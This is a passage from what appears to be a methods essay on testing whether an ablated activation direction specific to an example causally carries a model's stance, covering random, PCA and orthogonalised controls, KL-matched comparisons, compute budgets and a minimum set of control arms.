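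If removing the local direction weakens the stance no more than removing a random one of the same length, this suggests that any disturbance of that size weakens the stance. Kousar and Zia found this for most of the damage in the smallest MambaVision model. It is also possible that the test has too few items, or that the random change disturbs the model more than the local one despite having the same length. Comparing the effects at equal KL divergence distinguishes between these explanations. If the local direction has the larger effect at low disturbance and the two effects converge only at high disturbance, the model responds to the direction itself and full ablation was too strong to reveal it.

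The hardest pattern to interpret is a PCA direction having as large an effect as the local direction, because this can happen in three ways. The PCA direction may overlap the local direction, so that ablating it repeats the local ablation. The stance may be one of the main ways activations vary. Or many tasks may depend on both directions, so that ablating either one does general damage.

The decisive control is the PCA direction with its component along u removed. Cho and colleagues did the same in steering, where one control was the part of a random vector orthogonal to the fitted direction. This step makes little difference for a random vector but can make a large difference for a PCA direction. If the effect disappears once the overlap is removed, the original PCA control partly duplicated the treatment, and its result is not evidence against the local direction. If the effect remains,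 the researcher should check the model's answers to unrelated questions. Worse answers point to general damage, while unchanged answers suggest that the model represents the stance along more than one direction.

### Is this too much to ask?

One objection is that the full design takes too much compute, with about ten arms, several strengths and up to a hundred draws for each control. Written answers take the most, especially if a language model has to judge them. Log-odds take much less because they need only a single pass through each prompt. With 200 items, two conversations per item and 100 draws, one family of controls takes 40,000 passes. Luo and colleagues scored 123,264 passes for each combination of model and measure in their mirrored-prompt test. A study can therefore use log-odds for the many draws and collect written answers only for the main arms.

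The other objection, which has some merit, is that hardly any real direction could pass so many tests. If a study requires a direction to beat four controls, and each test would detect a real difference 80% of the time, the chance of passing all four is 41% when the tests are independent. The true figure is probably higher because the tests share the same fitted arm, but a rule this strict will still reject many real effects. Controls that retain part of the stance make the rule even harder to pass.

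It is better to choose one comparison in advance to test the claim and use the others to interpret the result. Luo and colleagues make a similar distinction in their protocol. A positive claim requires a fixed level of disturbance, strengths chosen without looking at the behaviour, a plot of effect against cosine, and a separate test for each part of the claim. A negative claim requires the retained alignment of the controls and an estimate of the smallest effect the test could have detected.

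The amount of evidence should also depend on the claim. A researcher who says only that ablating a direction changes the stance needs a baseline and enough items. A claim about a shared stance direction needs a matched random control and the opposite view, but no local arms. For the claim that a direction specific to an example carries causal weight beyond general disturbance, the minimum set is:

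- a do-nothing run on the same items, with the same software and numerical precision
- the local direction from a paraphrase and the global mean from other subjects, ablated at the same layers and tokens
- the two remainder arms, whose difference is the main result
- random directions matched for removed length, with at least 19 draws per item, which allows a p-value of 0.05
- agreement with the opposite view and answers to unrelated yes/no questions, scored in every arm
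- intervals that treat each subject as one unit

This set leaves out the PCA arm, the sign-randomised directions, restoration and the full curve. Omitting the PCA arm is reasonable only if the study reports that the local direction aligns weakly with the leading components of ordinary text, and if answers to the unrelated questions stay the same. The researcher needs the curve when full ablation nearly eliminates the stance in more than one arm, because results at a single strength then can't show which direction the model depends on more.
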